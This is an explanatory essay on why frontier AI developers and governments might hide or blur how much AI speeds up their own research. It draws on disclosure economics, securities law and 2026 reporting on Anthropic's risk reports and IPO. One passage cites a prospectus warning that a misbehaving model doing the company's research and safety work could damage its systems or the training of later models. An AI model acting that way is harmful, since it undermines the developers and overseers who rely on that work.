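# Why AI developers and governments may hide how much AI speeds up AI research

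## What a research speedup is and what it means to disclose one

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind in 2026. These companies use their models in their own research to write the code that trains the next model, run tests on it and sort through the results. This is called automated AI research and development, or automated AI R&D. Where it works, a company's models improve faster than they did when people did all the work. The company's research speedup is how many times faster they improve. A speedup of 2 means that the company makes in one year the progress that used to take it two.

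### How AI does AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: finding ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes writing code and gathering data), running them, and analysing the results. AI systems now do some of the work in each stage, though they are much better at carrying out a plan than at choosing one.

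Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* gives examples involving the company's model, Claude. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the faulty debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally have taken two or three days. The company also gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. By April 2026, a version called Claude Mythos Preview was making it run about 52 times as fast on average.

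The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked various models what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a model can often improve on an expert's mistakes, but people still set the direction.

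A better AI model can do more of the research that produces the next model, which can then do even more. Chan and colleagues point out that copies of a model can work in parallel and around the clock, as long as there is computing power to run them. In the limiting case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to model improvement, and others only to a process that runs without people. Recursive self-improvement in the loose sense has gone on for years, but Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it was "not there yet" in the strict sense.

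Several things slow the loop down. Experiments need chips, and faster researchers do not make chips arrive sooner. The easiest improvements also tend to come first, so later ones take more work. And the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, human reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code. A company can therefore have a real and even large speedup without a runaway process.

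### What the number measures

A speedup is the current rate of progress divided by an earlier rate. Anyone who states one has to choose a measure of progress and a baseline, and decide how much of the change to credit to AI.

One measure is "effective compute". *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, defines it by comparing an older model with a newer, better one. The increase in effective compute is the factor by which the developer would have had to scale up computing power to match the newer model with the older methods, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its methods halved the power needed for a given result, effective compute rose fourfold. Other analysts use an index that combines scores on many tests.

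The size of a reported speedup depends just as much on the baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when its overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when automation, rather than growth in computing power, plausibly accounts for the change. A company that compared itself with last year, when AI was already helping, could report a smaller speedup than one that compared itself with 2023, and both reports would be true.

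### Figures that look like a speedup

Lines of code are the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what the eightfold rise would imply. If coding makes up half of a researcher's job and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, puts the researcher's total output at the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the old level. Even that may be too high, because programmers who could use AI in an earlier METR trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and some new code is of little use. Kwa's central guess was about 2.5, though some METR colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

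How much faster staff feel they work is another quantity. The median answer in one Anthropic poll was about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) explains that, taken literally, this means the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into each hour. It calls an effect that large very unlikely. There are good reasons to doubt such polls. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey's size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also run an experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the error may not be the same size today, but the experiment shows that people can get even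 the direction wrong.

The pace of public releases can also mislead, because it may show outsiders too little of the progress. Companies practise internal deployment, which means using new models in-house, often before the public can and sometimes without ever releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected this practice to grow, because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, and a developer that automates their work may prefer to keep the means from its competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at Anthropic's record and found that the public models alone were consistent with progress that jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The record no longer fitted that pattern once he included the internal models.

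### Why a ninefold gain can become a twofold one

A simplified case, adapted from Cotra's argument, shows how these quantities can differ. In a normal year, a company doubles the computing power it trains with and finds methods that halve the power needed for a given result, so its effective compute doubles twice. A speedup of 2 would mean four doublings a year. Chips would still arrive at the old pace and supply only one of them. Better methods would have to supply three instead of one, so research on methods would have to go three times as fast.

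That research itself needs two things, people's work and computing power for experiments. Give them equal weight in the Cobb–Douglas formula and hold the growth of computing power to its old path:

speed of methods research = √(speed of researchers)

To triple the left side, the researchers must work nine times as fast. At that speed, the company's models improve twice as fast.

Cotra estimated that researchers would need to work four to nine times faster at the outset, and perhaps ten times faster after some months, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Kwa used a slightly different weighting, made no allowance for chips or for harder ideas, and put the requirement at about 3.5 times. The spread between 3.5 and 10 comes from assumptions that people outside the companies can't check well. Both calculations still imply that a report of researchers working several times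 faster is compatible with a speedup of 2 or less.

### What a company can reveal, and to whom

"Disclosing a speedup" can mean four different things, and a company can do one without the others.

| Layer of disclosure | What the company reveals |
|---|---|
| Figure | The speedup itself, or whether it has passed some threshold |
| Evidence | The grounds for the figure, such as internal test scores, records of computing use and staff interviews |
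| Methods | The techniques that produced the speedup, such as how the company trains its research agents and divides work among them |
| Model access | A chance to run the internal model and see what it can do |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed a speedup figure without all the evidence behind it. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive internal data and let them publish their main conclusions freely. It then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so readers had to take much of the assessment on trust.

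The audience matters as much as the layer. A developer can tell different things to the public, rivals, investors, outside evaluators and governments, but anything it tells the public also reaches its rivals. Private disclosure avoids this. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might share commercially sensitive metrics only with auditors or key officials, and that governments could collect them in confidence and combine them across the industry. Stix and colleagues propose that developers share details of internal systems with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Under either arrangement, a few dozen people could know about a speedup that is kept secret from everyone else.

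Concealment also comes in degrees. Most simply, a company can publish nothing about its pace. It can also withhold an accurate figure until the figure no longer matters. Or it can redact information, as Anthropic did, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Vague or selective wording leaves no such mark. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the doubt, which a worried reader would have wanted to know about. METR read both versions and, in its *Review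 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. At the far end of the scale is a false statement, such as a company announcing that it has no speedup when it believes its speedup is 2.

If a company's published account of its speedup differs from the truth, that does not prove the company hid anything, because it may not have known the truth. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as uncertain as the evaluators about what it showed overall. Proving that a developer hid its speedup therefore requires evidence of what its staff believed at the time.

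By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and had credited much of the gain to AI, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). OpenAI had announced an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic had urged its competitors to publish measures like its own, ABC News reported, while it kept most of the evidence for its own speedup private.

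Why would a developer, or a government with power over one, hide a speedup? How would hiding it affect rivals, relations between states, and the balance of power between the developer and everyone else?

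## Why silence should give a developer away, and when it does not

When a developer publishes nothing about its speedup, outsiders can still draw inferences by asking why it kept quiet. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Their starting point is that if sellers can prove their quality for free, all but the worst will do so, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Hiding should therefore fail, a result economists call unraveling.

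### How unraveling works

Suppose that developers' speedups are spread evenly between 1 and 3. Each developer knows its own speedup and can either publish proof of it or stay silent. The audience, perhaps a group of investors, pays each developer an amount equal to the speedup it believes that developer has. A developer that proves a speedup of 2.4 receives 2.4. A silent developer receives the average speedup of the silent developers, because the audience can't tell them apart.

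If nobody published, the audience would credit every developer with a speedup of 2, so any developer above 2 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then have speedups between 1 and 2, averaging 1.5, so those above 1.5 would want to publish too. The average of the rest would drop to 1.25, then to 1.125, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a speedup of exactly 1 has nothing to gain from publishing, and the audience credits any silent developer with that speedup.

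Milgrom proved a general version of this for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). He acknowledged that the argument was essentially Sanford Grossman's, published the same year in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Applied to developers, the argument is that a developer that can prove its speedup never has to accept a lower estimate. The audience's estimates are right on average, so if it underestimates no developer, it can't overestimate any either. It therefore estimates every developer's speedup correctly, and a developer gains nothing by staying silent.

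Being vague doesn't help a developer. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can make any true statement, however loose, such as that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard. The buyer protects himself by assuming the least favourable case the words allow. If a developer announced a speedup of "at least 1.5", readers would credit it with only 1.5.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The developer can withhold its figure but can't lie about it. Milgrom had in mind product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws.
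- Publishing costs nothing.
- The audience knows that the developer has a figure, and so can tell when it is holding something back.
- Everyone agrees on what the figure measures and on which direction is good news.
- The audience thinks the problem through to the end, and the developer cares only about what this audience believes.

Economists have relaxed these one at a time. What silence means turns out to depend heavily on which of them fails.

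### When publishing has a price

Disclosure can harm a firm when a rival, a regulator or some other party acts on the information, and economists call this harm a proprietary cost. In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the model. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, gives a simplified version that fits the running example.

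Let publishing cost every developer 0.5. A developer with speedup x then keeps x − 0.5 if it publishes. If everyone below x stays silent, silence pays (1 + x)/2. The developer at the cutoff is indifferent between the two:

x − 0.5 = (1 + x)/2

Doubling both sides gives 2x − 1 = 1 + x, so x = 2. Developers above 2 publish, and those below 2 stay silent and receive 1.5. A developer with a speedup of 1.9 loses 0.4 by staying silent, because the audience groups it with slower ones, but it would lose 0.5 by publishing. Silence is still bad news here, but much milder than before, because the audience learns only that the speedup is below 2.

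With a cost of c, the cutoff is 1 + 2c, so even a small cost can leave a lot hidden. If the cost is 1 or more, nobody publishes, so silence carries no information.

The cost may also shrink over time, for instance once rivals have made the same advance. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, points out that the cutoff then falls too, which might explain why companies report some things late. If the cost fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the cutoff would fall from 2 to 1.2, and a developer that had withheld a figure of 1.6 would now release it.

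Developers are even more likely to stay silent when their figures are rough, and estimates of research speedups are very rough. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson 2001) recounts a later result of Verrecchia's, that with a fixed cost of disclosure, the cutoff for disclosing rises as the information gets less precise. A rough figure shifts the audience's beliefs less, so the developer gains less by publishing it, while the cost stays the same.

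Smith also argues that developers would be better off if they could bind themselves never to disclose. In the example, the silent half receive 1.5 and the other half receive an average of 2.5, minus the 0.5 cost of disclosing, so the average across all developers is 1.75. If they had adopted a binding rule of silence before anyone measured anything, the audience would pay 2, because it could infer nothing about the figure from silence. The rule would be hard to keep, however, because a developer that later measured a speedup of 2.9 could get 2.4 instead of 2 by breaking it.

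### When the developer may have no figure

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information when disclosing it has no proprietary cost, meaning that it would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Dye's explanation was that a manager might not have the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended this idea.

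Return to free disclosure, but suppose that only half of the developers have measured their speedup. Of 1,000 developers, 500 have no figure and must stay silent. Their true speedups average 2, like everyone's. Those with a figure publish it if it is above some cutoff T. A share (T − 1)/2 of them fall below the cutoff and hide, and the hidden speedups average (1 + T)/2. The audience can't separate the two groups, so it pays silence the average over both. At the cutoff that average equals T:

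T = [500 × 2 + 500 × (T − 1)/2 × (1 + T)/2] ÷ [500 + 500 × (T − 1)/2]

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 7 = 0, which gives T = √8 − 1, or about 1.83. So 293 developers publish, while 207 hide their results and look the same as the 500 that have nothing to publish. The 207 have an average speedup of about 1.41 but are assumed to have one of 1.83.

In this case, about 71% of the silent developers really don't know their figure, so the rest can pretend that they don't either. But Smith shows that in this model the cutoff is always below the overall average, which here is 2. A developer that knows it is faster than average therefore always publishes, and pretending to have no figure helps only slow ones. The pretense also becomes less convincing as more developers measure. If nine in ten had measured, the cutoff would fall to about 1.48.

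Jung and Kwon also described how a company can reveal that it was withholding information. If outsiders learn some bad news on their own and the company promptly releases information showing that things are less bad than they feared, it evidently had that information all along. A developer would reveal this if it answered an outside estimate of 1.2 with internal records showing 1.6.

Smith thinks this model suits drug trials, where investors can't predict when results will arrive. Disclosure costs better explain silence when managers plainly know the facts, as when they redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. The model therefore fits some AI developers better than others. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for accelerated progress, so the company has to form some view of its own speedup and can't easily plead ignorance, as a developer with no such policy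 could. The model also treats measurement as a matter of luck, but a real developer can decide not to measure its speedup, and has a reason not to if it expects an awkward result.

### When only the fastest have something to lose

When publishing harms every developer equally, or when the measurement is doubtful, the fastest developers still publish. That changes if publishing harms only them. Suppose a government would restrict any developer it believed to have a speedup above 2.5, and the harm to that developer would be 1.5. Other developers lose nothing by publishing.

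A developer with a speedup of 3 would then keep only 1.5 if it published. If silence pays more than that, all the developers above 2.5 stay silent, and so do the slow ones below some cutoff t. The slow group takes up a stretch of length t − 1 on the scale and averages (1 + t)/2. The fast group takes up a stretch of length 0.5 and averages 2.75. At the cutoff, the average over both groups equals t:

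t = [(t − 1) × (1 + t)/2 + 0.5 × 2.75] ÷ [(t − 1) + 0.5]

This simplifies to t² − t − 1.75 = 0, so t is about 1.91. That is more than 1.5, so the fastest developers do prefer silence. It is also less than 2.5, so the government leaves silent developers alone.

Of 1,000 developers, the 293 with speedups between 1.91 and 2.5 publish. Another 457 stay silent because their speedups are lower, and 250 stay silent because theirs are higher. The audience credits each silent developer with a speedup of 1.91, which is right on average but overrates the slow ones by as much as 0.9 and underrates the fast ones by between 0.6 and 1.1. The developers with the largest speedups are all among the silent ones and make up about a third of them.

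The same numbers allow another outcome. If the audience paid only 1 for silence, even the developers above 2.5 would publish, since they would keep between 1 and 1.5. But a slightly higher payment would undo this outcome. If the audience paid 1.1, the developers below 1.1 would fall silent, along with those between 2.5 and 2.6. The silent developers would then average 1.8, so the audience would raise its payment and others of both kinds would fall silent, until the payment settled at 1.91.

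Smith credits the general version to Alfred Wagenhofer, who in 1990 modelled a firm facing an outsider that was more likely to act against it the better the firm's news was. Wagenhofer found equilibria in which the firm discloses only moderate news. In a related model from the same year, by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, a company tries to keep a new competitor out of its market. When outsiders are already optimistic about that market, the competitor will probably enter anyway, so silence protects little and unraveling returns. By the same reasoning, a developer gains less from silence when the government already assumes its speedup is large.

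Rivals may not be among the parties that punish good news. Smith notes that evidence of a company's own technical progress may lead competitors to produce less, which would give the company a reason to publish it. News that the whole market is growing has the opposite effect. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a CESifo working paper, models two opposing effects of disclosure. A firm that reveals the size of its innovation discourages its rival by showing that it is efficient, but the rival can also use part of what it learns to become more efficient. For an AI developer, the balance would depend on how much a speedup figure reveals about the methods behind it.

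### How people actually read silence

This argument assumes that the audience works out what silence implies, but experiments suggest that many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a game in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to pass it to a receiver, who then acts. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. On average, they accurately predicted how receivers would act, and those who expected to gain from silence used it more. Receivers' stated beliefs showed that many trusted silent senders too much, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

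Film releases provide a test outside the laboratory. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they skip this step, a practice known as cold opening. If filmgoers reasoned as Milgrom's buyer does, they would assume the worst about these films, and studios would gain nothing from cold opening. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo's *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) found that cold opening was associated with 10% to 30% more revenue across 1,303 films.

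Their follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), looks more closely at what might explain the gap. The data cover 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009, of which 163 were withheld from critics before release. The withheld films were generally poor. Critics later scored them 30 out of 100 on average, and none above 67. Brown and colleagues found that the withheld films earned between 35% and 55% more than films that had been about as likely to be withheld but were shown to critics.

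Two other findings fit the idea that audiences misjudged the silence. Viewers rated cold-opened films about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance, which suggests they were disappointed. The revenue gap was smaller in Mexico, where films tended to open later, when American reviews were already available.

Brown and colleagues warn that they can't show that withholding a film from critics caused the extra revenue, because studios choose which films to withhold. Among cold-opened films, heavy marketing went with lower revenue, which counts against one alternative they considered, that misleadingly good trailers account for the effect. Before 2006, when only 6% of films opened cold, the effect was much weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 2006 to 2009, when 18% did, it was strong. Brown and colleagues suspect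 that studios were quicker to learn how little filmgoers read into a missing review than filmgoers were to become suspicious.

They explain the pattern with a model in which people reason only a few steps. A filmgoer who doesn't consider the studio's motives assumes that an unreviewed film is average, or 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One who thinks a step further realises that studios would then withhold everything below 50, and guesses 25. Few people repeat this reasoning until their guess reaches zero.

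A little of this is enough to stop unraveling in the running example, even with no costs and no doubt about who has measured. Suppose half of the audience ignores the silence and values a silent developer at 2, while the other half works out the true average of the silent developers. Developers then stay silent below a cutoff x that solves x = ½ × 2 + ½ × (1 + x)/2. The cutoff is about 1.67, so a third of all developers can gain by hiding.

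Professional investors and government analysts have more at stake than filmgoers and may reason further about what silence means. But they get far less practice, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and outsiders may never learn what a silent one was hiding. This makes them more like the receivers who got no repeated feedback.

Companies don't always behave as the theory predicts. Smith cites Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues (2020), who studied managers' earnings forecasts statistically and found that managers volunteer bad news too often for these models to explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if they withhold it. A developer that had promised regular reports might publish a disappointing speedup for the same reasons.

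### Which assumptions fail for AI speedups

The most basic assumption is that developers tell the truth, and an outsider can't check a speedup the way a customer checks a product in a shop. If developers could lie without consequences, they would all claim a speedup of 3, and the audience would learn no more from a claim than from silence. Smith says auditors and the threat of lawsuits can keep disclosures honest. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic was a step towards an audit.

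Rules against false statements still allow vague ones, and to interpret these, Milgrom's sceptical reader needs to know which way the developer would like to mislead. Suppose a developer says only that its speedup is below 2. An investor who suspects exaggeration should assume the speedup is far below 2. A regulator who suspects understatement should assume it is just below 2, which is where Anthropic's private central estimate was when it published similar wording.

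The lack of a shared measure is a bigger problem. Milgrom also analysed a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A developer can choose among code output, staff surveys, test scores and effective compute, and compare each with whichever earlier year suits it. If it publishes only two numbers, a careful reader can assume the rest are no more flattering. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist, while outsiders don't know how many measures a developer keeps and so can't tell what is missing.

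Poor measurement also makes a developer's claim of ignorance easier to believe. When even Anthropic's researchers are unsure what their evidence shows, another company can say it has no reliable figure and nobody can easily contradict it. An agreed test that every frontier developer ran on a fixed schedule would make that claim much less believable. It would not reduce proprietary costs, so the fastest developers might still keep their results to themselves.

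Unraveling also requires every audience to fear the same thing. An investor who assumes the worst takes silence to mean a speedup near 1, but for a regulator worried about runaway progress, the worst is a speedup near 3. A developer with a low speedup would want to tell the regulator but not the investor, and one with a high speedup would want the reverse. Since a public figure reaches both, whether a developer publishes depends on whose reaction matters more to it.

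## What investors, recruits, customers, rivals and regulators each make of the news

Suppose a frontier developer announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research, and everyone believes it. An investor learns that the company's models will improve sooner than expected. A rival learns that automated research works and is worth copying. Recruits, customers and regulators draw their own conclusions.

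### How each audience reacts

Investors have the most obvious reason to welcome the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public that recursive self-improvement was the core of its business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who accept that plan will pay more for shares if they see evidence that it is working, so the company can raise the same money by selling a smaller stake.

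The same evidence can worry investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A misbehaving model could therefore damage the company's systems or the training of later models. A speedup might also make a lead less durable if competitors can soon build their own research agents. Will Hobbs, an investment manager, thought Anthropic's shares were too expensive given "the many unknowns surrounding moats" (lasting advantages over competitors), according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*.

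To recruits, a high speedup suggests that the company is ahead, that its shares may be worth more later, and that its researchers have the best tools. But it also means that machines are taking over part of the job, and people who fear runaway progress may not want to contribute to it. Because researchers are so scarce, even a small effect on hiring matters. Secrecy can also deter recruits. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that strict security can put off people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

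Customers who expect the models to keep improving may sign longer contracts, or they may wait for the next model. They may also suspect that the company keeps its best models for itself. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 while holding back a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If a company reports that AI is speeding up its research, this suspicion becomes more reasonable, especially for customers who build AI products themselves, because a developer has reason to keep its best research tools from competitors.

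The developer has the least to gain from telling its rivals. Even if it publishes only a figure for the speedup and not its methods, rivals learn that automating research is worth the investment and whose staff they should try to hire. A rival might give up in response, which would help the developer, but it might instead race harder.

Regulators and the public may treat the investors' good news as a reason to step in. They could demand tests or restrict the research, and Nolan lists nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. A developer can still gain by telling them about the speed-up. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could trade openness about internal systems for access to energy and government help with security. A company that wants rules for the whole industry also has to show why they are needed. The Miami Herald reported that when Anthropic published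 figures on its own automation in June 2026, it asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". A pause that also bound its rivals would harm Anthropic much less than stopping alone.

### Facing investors and rivals at once

Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, analysed firms that compete in research and want outsiders to know how good their prospects are. Such a firm can inform outsiders only by revealing information that directly helps its competitors, which makes its own knowledge less valuable. It therefore has a reason to reveal some of what it knows and keep the rest secret. Their earlier version (1980) dealt with a firm that issues new shares to pay for an investment it can't fully describe to the buyers.

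In November 2026, investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic shares at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Krudy reports. The existing owners therefore gave up 5.4% of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that unpublished evidence of a speedup would have persuaded investors that the company was worth 10% more, or $1.65 trillion. The same shares would then have been worth $89.1 billion, so silence would have cost the owners $8.1 billion.

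But if the evidence helped rivals, it would reduce the value of the whole company, not just the 5.4% for sale. If publication cut that value by more than about 0.5%, the loss would exceed $8.1 billion, and the owners would do better to keep quiet and accept the lower price.

A developer has more reason to publish if it must sell a larger share of itself. Had Anthropic needed $500 billion at the same valuation, it would have sold a third of the company, and silence would have cost the owners $50 billion. Publishing would have been worthwhile unless it destroyed more than about 3% of the company's value. So openness makes most sense for a developer that needs a lot of money relative to its worth, that investors badly underrate, and whose evidence is of little use to rivals. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the sale but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power,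 by Mowshowitz's count. He expects it to need still more, so it may well have to persuade investors again.

This also explains why a company might publish a figure but not its methods. The figure could persuade many investors while giving rivals little they can use.

In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) studied a firm whose financing deal is visible to both investors and a competitor. They found that the reasonable outcomes are those with the highest expected profit before financing costs, averaged over the kinds of firm it might be. One explanation is that investors pay the right price on average, so a strong firm's gain from being recognised is offset by a weak firm's loss. The competitor's reaction therefore determines which outcomes are reasonable.

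Suppose a developer is equally likely to be fast or slow. A fast one earns 100 if rivals don't know it is fast, and 80 if they do, because they copy it. A slow one earns 40 either way. Average profit is 70 with silence and 60 with openness, so both kinds choose financing that reveals nothing. If rivals would instead retreat from a developer they knew to be fast, and it then earned 120, average profit with openness would be 80, and openness would be the better choice. Gertner and colleagues found that in many cases strong and weak firms look alike in every reasonable outcome. Earlier work had concentrated on cases in which financing reveals that a firm is strong.

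Whether rivals share information also depends on how they compete. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, found that firms would commit to sharing information about their costs if they compete on how much they produce, and about demand if they compete on price. News of a speedup is more like information about costs, because a speedup makes each improvement cheaper to find. By this reasoning, developers that compete mainly by building capacity might agree to share such news, while developers in a price war would not.

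### What firms in other industries keep back

American companies can ask to redact sensitive parts of the contracts they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Robert Verrecchia and Joseph Weber reported in 2006 that companies were more likely to do this when they faced more competition. But shares in the companies that redacted were harder to trade, as one would expect if buyers feared that others knew more than they did.

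Stephen Glaeser found in 2018 that companies that came to rely more on trade secrets published less about those secrets but volunteered more about other things. On balance, outsiders knew less. An AI developer would fit this pattern if it often announced how much of its code AI writes but said nothing about how its research agents work.

The evidence that competition causes secrecy is mixed. *Multiple Audiences and Corporate Disclosure* (2007), a University of Maryland study, set out to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A manager who worries about competitors may also worry about investors, and which concern dominates can change over time.

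Companies that make self-driving cars are a closer parallel. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) about why these companies rarely share crash data. The interviewees saw knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". They also worried that the data would reveal how their machine-learning systems worked. The interviews show that people in the industry act as if sharing data would cost them money, though they can't show how much.

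A company's partners can reveal what it keeps secret. Before Anthropic's prospectus was public, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reconstructed the company's finances for investors. It included a reported contract to buy computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, which xAI's owner, SpaceX, had disclosed in a filing. Large purchases of computing power help outsiders estimate how much of a company's progress came from causes other than AI speeding up its research, although they don't show whether such a speedup occurred.

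### Reasons to exaggerate

A developer that wants money or recruits may prefer to overstate its speedup. *New and Improved* (Schmidbauer, 2014) models this incentive for ordinary products. Buyers can see that a firm has changed a product, but can't at first tell whether the change is any good. They correctly expect changed products to be better on average, which gives even firms whose changes are trivial or harmful a reason to present their products as new and improved.

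If four developers truthfully report a speedup of 2 and three others claim 2 when theirs is 1.1, the average speedup behind a claim is only about 1.6. A sensible audience will believe 1.6, so the honest developers get too little credit and the exaggerators too much. In Schmidbauer's model, buyers learn more by using the product. Investors would learn much more slowly whether a speedup was real, because a better AI model a year later might be the result of more chips.

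The rush to sell shares made such suspicions natural in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that three American companies might go public that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had done on a US exchange. Anthropic warned about self-improving AI three days after it sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. Fortune (2026) noted the timing in its report on the warning, which included the statistic that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company. By October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90%.

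The timing gives a motive but doesn't show that the figures were false. Anthropic had cautioned that its count of code overstated productivity, and the public version of its August risk report was more reassuring than the private one, which is the opposite of hype. Mowshowitz thought the company played down the danger of its technology in the prospectus to sound like a normal business.

Exaggerated claims may make disclosure safer for a developer that fears regulation. Officials who have heard many of them may dismiss a true report of a large speedup as marketing and do nothing. The developer could then truthfully say that it had told them.

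### What a public company has to say

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and filed the prospectus publicly, in a Form S-1, on 26 October. On 18 November, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, with trading due to begin the next day. In June, OpenAI was preparing its own confidential filing, according to the Miami Herald. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has been public for two decades.

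During the confidential stage of an IPO, the SEC can read a draft that investors and rivals can't. But AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors.

No US securities rule specifically requires a company to disclose how much AI speeds up its research. But a company that sells shares must describe its business, its main risks and any known trends likely to affect its results. It is liable if its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstates a material fact or omits one that the rules require or that readers need in order not to be misled by the rest. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A doubling of research speed would probably be material at a company whose plan depends on automating research.

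Even so, the company need not publish every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main rule against securities fraud just by staying silent, though it can by telling a half-truth. A developer that wrote that AI "may one day" speed up its research, while believing that AI had already doubled the pace, would take a legal risk that a silent developer might avoid. The law also lets companies keep trade secrets, so a developer could describe the effect of automation without explaining its methods.

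A publicly traded company generally can't give material news to favoured investors without telling everyone. It can still share such news with people who have agreed to keep it confidential, such as an outside evaluator. A publicly traded developer could therefore privately tell evaluators how much AI speeds up its research, but would have trouble telling only selected shareholders.

These rules probably deter exaggeration more than concealment. People who buy shares because of an inflated speedup lose money when the truth comes out, and they can sue. If a company hides a large speedup and the shares later rise, buyers gain and people who sold too early lose, but those sellers would have to show that the company misled them. The SEC also does not check the figures in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not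 passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

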